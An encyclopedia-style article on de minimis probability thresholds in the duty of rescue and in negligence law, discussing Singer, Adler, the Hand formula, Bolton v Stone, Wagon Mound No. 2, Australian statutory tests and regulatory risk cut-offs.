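# De minimis probability thresholds in duties of rescue and reasonable care

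## What a probability threshold on a duty measures

A de minimis probability threshold is a level of probability below which people may ignore a possible outcome, or may treat it categorically differently from likelier ones. The name comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles". Safety regulators routinely use such thresholds, and the best known is a one-in-a-million risk of cancer. Philosophers and lawyers ask whether an individual's duty to help other people, or to be careful not to harm them, still holds when the harm is very improbable or when nothing she does is likely to prevent it.

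### Two duties

The duty of rescue is a duty to help someone in serious danger when one can do so with only moderate sacrifice. The philosopher Peter Singer gave the standard case in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), where he imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in would muddy his clothes, but almost everyone agrees that he must do it.

Singer's general principle has a strong and a weaker version. The strong version holds that people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The weaker version applies only when the thing to be prevented is *very* bad and preventing it would not sacrifice anything morally significant. T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, when this takes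 only a slight or even moderate sacrifice. He also counts what a person has already given up in earlier rescues, so that the demands do not accumulate without limit.

How much sacrifice counts as moderate is disputed. Many bioethicists limit the duty to rescues that require minimal sacrifice. Rulli and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, question that limit with the case of a man who can save a child caught on railway tracks only by pushing his expensive sports car in front of the train. Many people think he is obliged to do so.

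The duty of reasonable care requires people to take the precautions a reasonable person would take against harming others, and breach of it is negligence. Suppose a contractor digs a hole in a pavement and goes home without putting a barrier round it. The contractor has been negligent, because the barrier would take five minutes and someone may well fall in after dark. According to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law that H2O's *Breach of Duty* reproduces, the primary factors in such a judgment are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of the precautions.

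The statement of the duty of care includes likelihood but sets no minimum. The principles of rescue hardly mention likelihood. Singer and Scanlon both write about what a person *can* prevent, as if she knew she would succeed, and Rulli and Millum describe rescue as averting "threats of near-certain, serious harm". We have to add something to these principles to know what happens to the duty of rescue at low probabilities.

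### What counts as a de minimis test

In *Why De Minimis?*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2007) defines a de minimis test broadly. A decision procedure contains one if, at some point, the decision-maker must determine whether the probability of some outcome is above or below a low threshold, and the answer bears in some way on her choice. An outcome can be any state of affairs, such as Jim getting cancer, a river overtopping a levee, or a certain model of toxicity being true. Adler had government agencies in mind, but the definition also applies to other decision-makers.

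Adler distinguishes several meanings of "the probability", and the distinction with the largest consequences is between simple and incremental probability. A simple probability is the probability that an outcome occurs, given a choice. An incremental probability is the difference an act or precaution makes to it. In Adler's example, Jim's chance of getting cancer is 0.01 if he is never exposed to some toxin and 0.0101 if he is. The simple probability of cancer, given exposure, is about one in 100, and the incremental probability is one in 10,000. A threshold of one in 1,000 falls between them, so a regulator who has not said which probability the threshold applies to could defend either regulating the toxin or ignoring it.

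One can also describe the toxin's contribution as a simple probability, by changing the outcome from "Jim gets cancer" to "the toxin gives Jim cancer". Often this makes no practical difference, but the two descriptions give different figures when the same thing both harms and protects. Imagine a medicine that kills one patient in 10,000 and saves a different one in 10,000 from dying of something else. Its incremental effect on a patient's chance of death is zero, but there is a one-in-10,000 chance that it kills her. Someone who thinks mainly about duties not to harm will arguably care about the chance that it kills her, while someone who thinks about keeping people alive will care about the incremental effect.

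Adler next distinguishes probability as degree of belief from probability as frequency. An example that Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) use in *Against the De Minimis Principle* to make a point about confidence also helps to show the difference. Suppose you know that one coin is fair and that another is either double-headed or double-tailed. Your degree of belief in heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both, but the frequency of heads over many tosses is about 0.5 for the fair coin and either 0 or 1 for the trick coin. Frequencies also depend on the class one picks. For example, Jim's risk as a man of fifty differs from his risk as a man of fifty who smokes. When a danger has no track record, people may have only degrees of belief to go on, and it then matters whose beliefs are used.

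Thresholds may also be numerical, such as "below one in a million", or verbal, such as "very unlikely" or "reasonably certain not to cause harm". Most people think about their own duties in verbal terms, which are vague, so two people who agree on the probability of a harm can still disagree about whether it is "unlikely".

Finally, a probability may cover a year, a lifetime or any other period. Adler mentions the "100-year flood", a flood of a size that has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any given year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood during a typical thirty-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. A homeowner who ignores every risk below 2% *per year* would ignore this one.

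### Danger, success and difference

In a rescue, people tend to run together three probabilities: that someone is in danger, that this person will survive if one helps, and the difference one's help makes overall. If helping does not itself put anyone in danger, they fit together like this:

difference = P(danger) × [P(survival, if in danger and one helps) − P(survival, if in danger and one does not)]

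In the pond case, all of these probabilities are close to one because the child is plainly drowning, the water is shallow, and nobody else is around. Although the case helps show that a duty exists, it is therefore poorly suited to identifying which probability the duty depends on.

In another case, a hiker has failed to return from the mountains in winter. There is a 90% chance that he is injured and a 10% chance that he went home without telling anyone. Three hundred searchers and a helicopter are already out. If he is injured, they have an 80% chance of reaching him in time. A late volunteer could give up her evening to walk a path that two teams have already covered, which would raise that chance to 80.001%. The danger is very probable, and so is a successful rescue if she takes part, but her help raises the probability of a rescue by only 0.9 × 0.00001, or nine in a million.

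The same nine in a million can arise in other ways. Suppose nobody else is searching, and a lone walker has a one-in-100,000 chance of finding the hiker in a huge range. Or suppose someone passes a coat beside a lake. There is a one-in-100,000 chance that its owner is in trouble in the water, and if he is, a 90% chance that the passer-by could save him.

| Case | Chance of danger | Survival if she helps | Survival if she does not | Difference overall |
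|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded search | 0.9 | 0.80001 | 0.8 | 0.000009 |
| Lone search | 0.9 | 0.00001 | 0 | 0.000009 |
| Coat by the lake | 0.00001 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.000009 |

*The survival columns assume that the person is in danger.*

A threshold on the overall difference treats these cases identically, though they feel different. The late volunteer is not needed, the lone walker has almost no chance of succeeding, and the person by the lake probably has nobody to save.

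Singer argues that the number of other possible helpers does not lessen anyone's obligation. This is compatible with the late volunteer's excuse and with a threshold on incremental probability, though he does not propose one. In his example, the people around the pond have noticed the child but are doing nothing, so their presence does not reduce the difference another person could make. Someone already wading in would reduce it. Singer allows for this when he says that it matters whether others have given to famine relief, or will predictably give, and that those who give later need not give more than is still needed.

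David Miller treats crowds differently in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*. He argues that when several people could carry out a rescue, they share the responsibility jointly until a fair procedure divides it, and each then owes a share. If the search coordinator fairly assigns the twice-walked path to the late volunteer, the volunteer would seem to owe the walk on this account, however little it adds. Her duty depends on her part in the joint effort, and the nine-in-a-million probability does not affect it.

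### What changes below the threshold

Even if the volunteer's contribution falls below the relevant threshold, it is unclear what follows. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) describes de minimis risks as ones that people can ignore or treat "categorically differently", and that description covers at least three quite different consequences.

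The most drastic option is to leave the outcome out of deliberation, so that the volunteer reasons as if the hiker's prospects were the same whether or not she goes. In decision theory this usually takes the form of probability discounting, which treats probabilities below a threshold as zero. As Lundgren and Stefánsson point out, ignoring a risk in this sense is not the same as accepting it. A patient may accept a high risk of side effects because a medicine will do her a great deal of good, but she has weighed that risk, and it is not de minimis. An ignored risk is removed before any weighing. One odd result is that if the volunteer happens to be on the path anyway, she has no reason even to glance around for the hiker.

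A milder consequence is that the duty lapses but a reason to act remains. Miller draws this distinction when he varies the pond case and asks whether the passer-by still has "a duty, as opposed merely to a reason", to go in. The difference matters on his view because he takes the duty of rescue to be enforceable. If a strong swimmer sits and watches someone drown, a non-swimmer may threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea. Without a duty, the threat would be unjustified. If only a reason remained, the hiker's life would still count in favour of joining the search, but the volunteer would do no wrong by staying at home.

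Alternatively, the threshold may only switch the decision-maker to a simpler procedure. Adler describes how agencies sometimes use thresholds as screens, carrying out a full analysis above the threshold and applying a simple rule below it, such as choosing the less burdensome regulation. This saves effort if using the screen and the simple rule takes less work than the full analysis. The volunteer's equivalent might be "go home if the coordinator has enough people". Such a rule should be judged by how well it works over many searches, and someone can follow it while believing that every small probability matters morally.

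An argument for one of these uses does not necessarily support the others. Busy people cannot think about everything, which is a decent reason to use a threshold as a screen, but no reason to believe that a duty lapses once someone has considered the small probability and knows roughly what it is.

### Thresholds and small weights

The main alternative to a threshold is expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In one of his illustrations, Adler values a life at $6 million. At that value, the late volunteer's nine-in-a-million chance is worth $54. If the burden of spending an evening on a freezing mountain is valued at more than $54, the calculation favours her staying at home.

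This answer didn't require a threshold, because the small probability made the expected benefit smaller than the cost. We can test whether someone believes in a threshold by holding the probability fixed and changing something else, such as the number of people missing. If a party of forty is missing, and the volunteer's walk adds nine in a million to the chance of saving them all, the expected value rises to $2,160, which may well be worth an evening. Someone who applies a threshold to the probability would give the same answer however many hikers were missing.

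Adler makes the same point formally. For any outcome *O*, the expected value of an act is

P(*O*) × (expected value if *O* occurs) + (1 − P(*O*)) × (expected value if *O* does not occur)

where all the terms assume that one performs the act. As the probability of *O* falls, the first term loses weight in proportion, and there is no point at which its treatment changes in kind. Treating small probabilities as zero introduces a jump. With a threshold of one in a million and a disaster that would kill a million people, a probability just above the line counts as one expected death and a probability just below it counts as none. The more people the disaster would kill, the bigger the jump.

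Lundgren and Stefánsson report that Martin Peterson calls a risk de minimis when its probability is low enough, whatever its severity, while Joseph Fiksel looks at its expected value. Under Fiksel's definition, the risk to the party of forty could be above the threshold while the risk to the single hiker is below it. This avoids some of the insensitivity to stakes, but someone still has to justify where the threshold is set.

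Adler concludes that no moral theory he examines gives fully rational and conscientious decision-makers a good reason to use a threshold. He thinks thresholds might still help real people save effort, but that nobody has a good method for telling which ones are worth having. Lundgren and Stefánsson doubt that thresholds would help even these people, because applying one properly would mean considering all the risks that a whole population faces over time, which people with limited time and knowledge cannot do. According to Stefánsson and Lundgren, Terje Aven and Seif have replied that the de minimis principle is a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice".

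A defender of a threshold also has to say which probability it applies to. If a threshold of one in 10,000 applies to the chance that someone is in danger, it excuses only the person who passes the coat by the lake. If it applies to the chance that the victim survives with help, it excuses only the lone walker. It excuses the late volunteer only if it applies to the difference her help makes, and then it excuses everyone else too.

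## How negligence law treats small probabilities

Negligence law is a natural place to look for a worked-out rule on small probabilities, because courts have to decide disputes about harms that seemed unlikely beforehand. Nearly all of these disputes are about care, since the common law imposes no general duty to rescue strangers. American lawyers usually start from United States v. Carroll Towing Co., a case about a barge, and English lawyers from Bolton v. Stone, a case about a cricket ball.

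### The barge and the formula

On the afternoon of 4 January 1944, the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges moored outside it. The crew of a tug wanted to move a different barge, but a line between two rows of barges was in the way. The tug's captain sent a deckhand and a "harbormaster" to make sure the *Anna C*'s row was safely moored and then throw off the line. They adjusted the ropes until they were satisfied and went back to the tug. The tug had gone about 75 feet when the ropes gave way and all six barges drifted down the river. The *Anna C* drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom.

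Two tugs came to help. Both had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, who looked after it, had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous afternoon and hadn't come back. The barge tipped over, spilled its flour and sank.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit had to decide whether a barge's owner should bear part of the loss because the bargee was away. Judge Learned Hand found no general rule in the earlier decisions. Courts had blamed the owner of a vessel whose bargee went ashore for breakfast when dockworkers were apt to cast off her lines. They had excused another whose bargee was away for the night, when nobody had reason to expect trouble. Hand thought the results varied with the danger. An owner's duty, he wrote, depends on the probability that the barge will break away (*P*), the gravity of the injury if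 she does (*L*), and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is liable when *B* is less than *P* times *L*.

Under the Hand formula, omitting a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Hand did not assign numbers to these terms. He noted that workers were constantly and hastily moving barges in that part of the harbour, during short January days in wartime, but also that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. It left open whether the bargee had to be there at night. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

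### What the precaution changes

Hand's *P* is the probability that the barge breaks away. It is a simple probability, as defined above, and a bargee on board would hardly have changed it, because the court thought that the deckhand and the harbormaster would have ignored any protest he made about the ropes. He would have been useful after the collision, when he would have gone below, found the leak and called for help. If we multiply the chance of breaking away by the whole resulting loss, we credit him with preventing damage that he could not have prevented.

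To avoid this, we can compare the expected costs with and without the precaution. Let *p*₀ be the probability of the harm without it and *p*₁ the probability with it. Without the precaution, the expected cost is *p*₀*L*. With it, the expected cost is *B* + *p*₁*L*. The precaution lowers the total when

*B* + *p*₁*L* < *p*₀*L*

or, rearranging, when

*B* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L*

Under the marginal version of the Hand formula, a precaution is required when its extra cost is less than the reduction in the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. The relevant probability is therefore the amount by which the precaution lowers the risk.

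Suppose a fence would cut the chance of a $1 million injury from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. That reduction of 2 in 1,000 makes the fence worth up to $2,000. Someone who used the original probability would value the fence at $3,000 and wrongly insist on one that cost $2,500.

If a precaution makes the harm less severe as well as less likely, the right-hand side becomes *p*₀*L*₀ − *p*₁*L*₁, where *L*₀ and *L*₁ are the losses without and with the precaution. For the bargee, it is easier to treat the sinking as a separate harm. Suppose the barge has a 1 in 1,000 chance on a given day of drifting off and being holed. It then sinks nine times in ten if nobody is aboard and one time in ten if the bargee is, and sinking adds $50,000 to the loss. (These figures are invented.) Having him aboard lowers the chance of sinking from 9 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, which is worth 0.0008 × $50,000, or $40 a day.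 The collision damage is left out of the calculation because it happens either way.

The marginal version also has to be applied to each precaution separately. Suppose the fence costs $500 and is worth $2,000, and adding a net on top would cost another $1,500 and cut the remaining risk from 1 in 1,000 to 0.5 in 1,000. The net is worth only $500, so it isn't required. But the fence and net together cost $2,000 and are worth $2,500, so they pass as a package, even though three quarters of the money goes on a net that fails by itself. So it matters a good deal which precaution a claimant says the defendant should have taken.

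When one can spend any amount *x* on safety, and *p*(*x*) is the probability of harm that remains, the total cost is *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. With diminishing returns, this is lowest where

−*p*′(*x*)*L* = 1

At that point the last dollar spent on safety prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

### A formula without a floor

Under this algebra, no probability is too small to count. A precaution with cost *B* that lowers the probability of harm from *p*₀ to *p*₁ is required whenever the loss exceeds *B*/(*p*₀ − *p*₁), however small the reduction. If the $2,000 fence lowered the probability by two in a million, it would be required against any loss above $1 billion. If it lowered the probability by two in a billion, the loss would have to exceed $1 trillion.

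The formula has no fixed probability threshold, though it can appear to have one in everyday accidents because the losses are limited. The break-even point depends on the cost of the precaution. If a life is valued at $6 million, Adler's illustrative figure, a $60 precaution against one person's death is due only if it lowers the chance of death by more than 1 in 100,000. For a six-cent precaution, the break-even point would be 1 in 100 million, and a free precaution would have no break-even point.

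Hand was writing about barges, and he said only that the algebra would "possibly" help clarify the idea, so it would be a stretch to treat his opinion as authority on one-in-a-billion chances of enormous losses. Still, anyone who accepts the formula as a general account of reasonable care must also accept that such chances can require precautions, unless they add a separate probability threshold.

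### Six balls in thirty years

English judges seemed to add a minimum probability threshold to negligence law in *Bolton v Stone* (1951). On 9 August 1947, a visiting batsman hit a ball out of the Cheetham Cricket Ground in Manchester. It badly injured Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road outside her house, just under 100 yards from the batsman. The club had played there since about 1864, and the road dated from 1910. A seven-foot fence separated the ground from the road, and because the ground sloped upwards, the top of the fence was about 17 feet above the pitch. Miss Stone sued the club's committee and members. She lost at trial and won in the Court of Appeal, but the House of Lords decided for the club.

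Nobody had counted the escaped balls. Witnesses could establish that about six had landed in the road over roughly thirty years, and they knew of no earlier injury. (One report of Lord Porter's speech gives the period as 38 years, another as "about thirty", and a later judgment as 28.) A neighbour whose house was substantially nearer the cricket ground remembered five or six balls hitting it or landing in his yard in the last few years, but Lord Porter set this aside because the case was about danger to people in the road. Two members with more than thirty years at the club said they had never seen a hit there like the one in this case.

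In *Bolton v Stone*, Lord Reid was willing to assume that a cricket ball was hit into the road once every three seasons, which was more often than Miss Stone had proved. The road was quiet, and often nobody would be where a ball could land. If one ball in a thousand hit somebody, an injury would occur about once in 3,000 years.

The judges agreed that this was not enough to make the club liable, but it is less clear why. The New Zealand Law Journal's *Negligence* (1951) reported that they all agreed on the law. Stephen Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, finds a split. On his reading, a majority thought that the risk was not reasonably foreseeable, and so never considered how much care the club should have taken.

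The speeches support Gilles. Lord Porter did not think that a reasonable man would have anticipated the injury. Lord Radcliffe thought the accident was quite foreseeable, but that a reasonable man who considered the odds would neither have given up the ground nor raised the fence; "he would have done nothing." Lord Porter thus sets a threshold for which risks people have to think about, while Lord Radcliffe judges what they should do after thinking about them. Lord Porter even suggested that the club would be in a stronger position if the risk was so small that it had never occurred to them than if they had considered it and decided to do little. That is hard to accept as a general rule, since it favours people who don't look for risks.

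Lord Reid's speech matters most for small probabilities. He held that a person must avoid an operation that he knows could injure people on a neighbouring road only if the injury is likely or a reasonable man, "careful of the safety of his neighbour", would regard the risk as material. In deciding whether a risk was material, or "substantial", he considered how serious the injury might be but refused to consider how difficult it would be to reduce the risk. He said that a club should not play cricket on a ground at all if it could not do so without creating a substantial risk.

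The club may therefore ignore a risk below some threshold, but must remove any risk above it or stop playing, whatever the cost. If an injury is valued at $1 million and the threshold is one injury in 1,000 years, the club owes the people in the road nothing at one in 1,001 years but may have to abandon its ground at one in 999. Under the Hand formula, the same change in risk raises the most the club would have to spend from $999 a year to $1,001. Lord Reid would have said, rightly, that "substantial" has no sharp edge, but somewhere in the range where the word is vague, the club still goes from owing nothing to having to remove the risk or stop playing.

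His test also depends on the probability that a ball hits someone, not on how much a higher fence would reduce that probability. This is convenient for a defendant whose risk falls below the threshold, because nobody needs to work out how effective a fence would be. Above the threshold the rule is severe, since the club can't argue that the only fence it could afford would be nearly useless.

The verdict is weak evidence about which approach is correct. With one injury in 3,000 years and a $1 million loss, the marginal formula would require the club to spend up to about $333 a year on a fence that stopped every ball. If raising the fence cost more than that, the club wins on either approach. The case may also have been unusual. *Six and out?* (Lunney, 2003) reports that the club, unlike most defendants, had no liability insurance, and that half a century later this was still the only reported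 case in which a cricket club had escaped liability in such circumstances.

### When removal costs nothing

The cricket case did not settle whether someone may ignore a risk too small to be material even when removing it would be no trouble. Lord Reid answered that question fifteen years later in the judgment he gave for the Privy Council in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*, an appeal from New South Wales reported in 1967.

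In October 1951 the engineers of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly let a large quantity of furnace oil overflow into Sydney Harbour. It drifted to a wharf where workers were using welding torches to repair two other ships. The wharf's manager saw the oil, stopped the work and asked for advice, and was told it was safe to carry on. Two days after the spill the oil caught fire, most probably because a drop of hot metal set fire to some material floating in it, which burned long enough to ignite the oil. The fire badly damaged the wharf and both ships.

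Oil of this kind is extremely difficult to light in the open. The trial judge found that the ship's officers, had they thought about it, would have regarded a fire as possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances. He concluded that the fire was not reasonably foreseeable and that the owners of the damaged ships could not recover for negligence.

The owners of the wharf had already lost a lawsuit over the same fire, because the judge found that the defendant could not have been expected to know that the oil would burn on water. The Privy Council explained that the evidence in that case was different because the wharf's own manager had restarted the welding. If the wharf's owners had proved that a ship's engineer should have foreseen a fire, the defendant could have replied that their manager should have foreseen it too, and at that time a claimant's own negligence was a complete defence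 in New South Wales. They therefore had little reason to show that the probability was above zero. The shipowners did not have this problem, and they produced evidence of a small but real chance. The probability that a court uses thus depends partly on what the parties find it useful to prove.

Lord Reid accepted that the chance was small but still held the defendant liable. He said the cricket case did not mean that people may neglect any risk of that size in any circumstances. A reasonable man would neglect it only if he had "some valid reason for doing so", such as the considerable expense of eliminating it. The engineer had no such reason, since discharging the oil was an offence and wasted money. An alert engineer would have noticed the discharge early and stopped it, and would not have ignored even a remote fire risk when removing it "presented no difficulty, involved no disadvantage,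 and required no expense".

This makes cost part of the test for small risks, but some possibilities are still too unlikely to count. Lord Reid distinguished a real risk from "a mere possibility which would never influence the mind of a reasonable man". Possibilities of that sort, which he also called far-fetched, don't have to be weighed against the cost of preventing them. The Hand formula has no such category. If closing a valve costs nothing and lowers the chance of a fire by one in a trillion, the formula requires someone to close it.

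The case may prove less about tiny risks than it seems to. The engineer already had decisive reasons to stop the spill, because it was polluting the harbour, breaking the law and losing oil. The risk of fire only had to be real enough to make the defendant liable for fire damage as well as pollution, not to make the spill wrongful by itself. A cleaner example would be a lawful, otherwise harmless act that had a tiny chance of causing a disaster and could be avoided without any sacrifice. Such examples are rarer than one might expect, because most things people do have some purpose.

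### The Australian screens

The High Court of Australia took up the idea of a real risk in *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980). According to lawlife's online case note, *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt*, an inexperienced water-skier became quadriplegic after an accident on a lake. He said signs marked "deep water" beside a channel had led him to believe the water in front of them was deep. A jury found for him, and the High Court upheld the verdict with one judge dissenting.

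Justice Mason divided the inquiry into two stages. A court first asks whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen a risk of injury. Any risk that is not "far-fetched or fanciful" qualifies, even an extremely unlikely one. If there was such a risk, the court then asks how a reasonable person would have responded, and weighs the risk's magnitude and probability against the expense, difficulty and inconvenience of reducing it and any conflicting responsibilities. The low threshold at the first stage excludes only wild possibilities and leaves the decision about other risks to this balancing.

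In 2002 an Australian review panel led by the judge David Ipp proposed that failing to guard against a risk should count as negligence only if the risk was "not insignificant". The panel meant this phrase to indicate a slightly higher probability than "not far-fetched or fanciful", but a lower one than "substantial". Several states adopted the test. Under New South Wales's Civil Liability Act 2002, a person who fails to take a precaution is not negligent unless the risk was foreseeable and "not insignificant", and a reasonable person would have taken the precaution. To decide what a reasonable person would have done, courts consider the probability and seriousness of the harm, the burden of the precaution, and the social utility of the activity that creates the risk.

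We can therefore put the three phrases in order, though nobody has attached numbers to them. It is also uncertain how far severity can make up for low probability at this stage, and Peterson's and Fiksel's definitions of a de minimis risk differ on this point. If severity can make up for it, a one-in-a-million chance of flooding a town may pass the screen when the same chance of flooding a shed does not. The screen then becomes a rough version of the balancing that is meant to follow it.

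The answer may also depend on how one describes the risk. In *Roads and Traffic Authority of NSW v Dederer* (2007), the High Court of Australia considered the claim of someone who had jumped from a bridge into shallow water. Its summary of the issues puts characterising the risk before assessing its probability. That order is sensible because the chance that some young person will jump off a popular bridge this summer may be close to one, while the chance that a given jump will end in paralysis is small.

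### A freak accident

*Cornish Glennroy Blair-Ford v CRS Adventures Ltd* (2012), an English High Court decision, is a good test of how a de minimis screen works when a precaution would have been very easy to take. Glenn Blair-Ford, a fit forty-year-old teacher, was on a school trip to an outdoor centre in Devon. The instructors ran a "Mini-Olympics" on the lawn that included a wellington-boot-throwing contest. To give the children a chance, the teachers had to throw the boot backwards between their legs. Blair-Ford threw it as hard as he could, toppled forward with his hands still between his knees, and landed on his head. He was left permanently paralysed in all four limbs.

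He argued that the injury was a logical and foreseeable result of throwing that way, and that an adequate risk assessment would have led the centre to change the throw. The centre replied that nobody could have foreseen this or any similar serious injury. It had assessed the evening's other hazards, such as rough ground and poor light, in writing. Mr Justice Globe rejected the claim and accepted that the injury was a freak accident.

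This is puzzling under the Hand formula, because the loss was enormous and a different throw, or a warning not to swing so hard, would have been almost no burden. If the formula uses the probability one would assign after thinking about the mechanics of the throw, the centre probably should have changed the throw. But someone had to think about the mechanics first. The instructor in charge had seen adults throw boots like that when she was a child, and she remembered watching another teacher practise it safely. She had also considered having the teachers use their weaker hand, but thought that would be worse because the boot might slip and hit somebody.

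Even a precaution that takes nothing to carry out can take a lot of effort to identify. An instructor who had to imagine every way that each party game could break somebody's neck would have no time to run the games. Sparing people that effort seems to be the strongest reason for a foreseeability test in freak-accident cases, but this reason doesn't help a defendant whose job is to look for the risk.

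Courts have continued to hear claims about cricket balls. David (2021), in *Reasonable foreseeability; Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council*, compares Miss Stone's case with a claim by someone walking along the boundary path of a pitch. The council won on appeal in 2020, even though a walker on the boundary is much more exposed than someone in a road behind a fence.

### Balancing or the size of the risk

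Lawyers disagree about what these decisions have in common. Richard Posner and William Landes, who apply economics to law, think that negligence means failing a cost-benefit test, and Posner thinks the Hand formula defines it in both American and English law. Ernest Weinrib and Richard Wright think that negligence belongs to corrective justice, which concerns what people owe to those they wrong, and that judges make relatively little use of balancing. Weinrib and Wright rely heavily on English cases, especially Lord Reid's judgments.

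English cases are better evidence than American ones for this purpose. As Gilles explains, most American negligence trials end in a jury verdict without reasons, whereas English judges try nearly all civil cases alone and have to explain themselves. He describes three readings of what they do:

- On the *substantial-risk* reading, it is negligent to create a substantial, foreseeable risk to others, however hard it would have been to avoid.
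- On the *balancing* reading, it is negligent to omit a precaution only if its costs are smaller than its benefits.
- On the *disproportionate-cost* reading, people must take precautions against foreseeable risks unless the cost is out of proportion to the risk. If "out of proportion" meant more than three times the benefit, the fence worth $2,000 would be due at any price up to $6,000.

Gilles agrees with Weinrib and Wright that, in the oil case, Lord Reid accepted balancing for small risks but kept his old rule for substantial ones. But he finds that this compromise had almost no influence. Between the two decisions, the House of Lords used balancing at least six times, four of them in cases involving employers, and Lord Reid did so himself every time. None of those judgments restricted balancing to small risks. Gilles has found no later case in which an English judge relied on the oil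 case to apply the old rule to substantial risks.

This is strong evidence against the claim that English law follows Lord Reid's rule for substantial risks, but weaker evidence for Posner's claim. Gilles reports that judges routinely balance costs and benefits in workplace cases, but elsewhere they sometimes just ask what a reasonable person would have done. When they do balance, they rely on impressions rather than figures. He says that typical judgments for the worker and for the employer are almost identical apart from the conclusion and a few words such as "quite" and "very". If he had to choose a formulation, he would say that people must take precautions whose costs are not disproportionate to their benefits.

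Some Australian judges have been openly wary of arithmetic. In a 2005 case about a swimmer, two members of the High Court of Australia, Chief Justice Gleeson and Justice Kirby, recalled the court's earlier remark that householders don't put notices on their front doors warning visitors of every danger inside. They wrote that this remark described what the community regards as reasonable and was "not the product of a calculus". Those standards arguably reflect a rough sense of costs and benefits, but a court that relies on them is still applying the standards rather than the formula, and it would be difficult to show that the two match closely.

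How judges should reason is also a separate question from how they do. Gregory Keating, an American tort scholar, argues that the duty should depend on the size of the risk because the costs of precautions and the injuries fall on different people. For significant risks of death or devastating injury, he thinks people should take the precautions that an activity can feasibly bear, even when the next dollar spent would prevent less than a dollar of harm. He objects that the marginal formula adds the club's costs to the pedestrian's injuries as if one person bore both.

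### Two test cases

The readings differ most clearly at the extremes. In one hypothetical case, an open valve creates a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 million fire, and closing it would cost nothing. In another, a ball from a cricket ground injures somebody one year in ten, at a cost of $100,000 each time, and the only remedy is to move the club, which would cost $50,000 a year.

| Reading | The valve | The cricket ground |
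|---|---|---|
| Balancing (Hand formula) | Close it | Keep playing |
| Disproportionate cost | Close it | Depends whether five times the benefit is too much |
| Substantial risk only | May leave it open | Move or stop |
| Substantial risks removed, smaller real ones balanced | Close it, unless a fire is far-fetched | Move or stop |
| Far-fetched risks screened out, the rest balanced | Close it, unless a fire is far-fetched | Keep playing |
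| Insignificant risks screened out, the rest balanced | May leave it open, if the risk is insignificant | Keep playing |

The valve case counts against the pure form of the substantial-risk reading, because it seems wrong to leave a stranger exposed to even a small danger for no reason. Lord Reid evidently came to agree. Statutes that cover only risks that are "not insignificant" have the same problem if a one-in-a-million risk is insignificant. Their defenders can fairly say that courts shouldn't spend time on such risks, but that is a reason to limit lawsuits. It doesn't follow that the engineer may leave the valve open.

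The cricket ground is a harder case for the balancing reading. Moving would cost $50,000 a year and prevent $10,000 of expected injuries, so the Hand formula allows the club to keep playing there, even though a ball will hit someone about every ten years. The members would enjoy the cricket while the neighbours suffered the injuries, so Lord Reid's answer, that the club should stop, looks attractive here.

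The substantial-risk reading looks less attractive when applied to driving. Drivers as a group will certainly kill people, and the only way to remove that risk completely is to stop driving. Lord Porter raised this worry in the cricket case, when he said that if a bare possibility of injury were enough, nobody could safely drive a car or fly an aeroplane. A defender of this reading could reply that each careful journey creates only a tiny risk. But then the answer depends on whether one counts single journeys or years of driving, and the test doesn't specify which. Keating's version handles driving better, because it requires only as much safety as is compatible with people continuing to drive.

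Balancing costs against benefits depends much less on how risks are grouped than a threshold on the chance of injury does. If a thousand grounds each need the $2,000 fence from the earlier example, the fences cost $2 million in total and prevent two injuries worth $1 million each, so the comparison is the same as for one ground. Without fences, however, the chance of an injury is 0.3% at one ground and about 95% across all thousand, if the grounds are independent, so whether the risk falls below a threshold can depend on the grouping. Gilles notes that English judges sometimes consider risks in aggregate, reasoning that a precaution that was due in the case before them was due in all similar cases.

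Another possible answer is that the cricket club may keep playing but should pay the people it hurts. Lord Radcliffe said in Miss Stone's case that he could see nothing unfair in making the club compensate her. He still decided against her, because negligence law makes people pay only when they have done something culpable, and he did not think the club had.

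## Numerical cut-offs in safety regulation

Judges can call a risk "substantial" without quantifying it. This is harder for agencies that have to rule on thousands of chemicals, waste sites and reactors, and many of them have set numerical cut-offs.

### Whose risk, and over what period

Adler collected the main American examples in 2007 from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and flood and earthquake planning. Agencies can revise these figures, so the table records practice in 2007.

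| Hazard | Whose risk | Period | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-causing air pollutants (EPA) | The most exposed person | Lifetime | 1 in 1 million |
| Inactive waste sites (EPA) | Someone with the "reasonable maximum exposure" | Lifetime | 1 in 1 million |
| Some cancer-causing food additives (FDA) | Someone who consumes more than 90% of people do | Lifetime | 1 in 1 million |
| Workplace carcinogens (OSHA) | A worker exposed for a whole working life | Lifetime | About 1 in 1,000 |
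| Reactor accidents (Nuclear Regulatory Commission) | An average person living near the plant | One year | 1 in 2 million |
| Floods (federal insurance, many levees) | No particular person: a flood strikes a place | One year | 1 in 100 |
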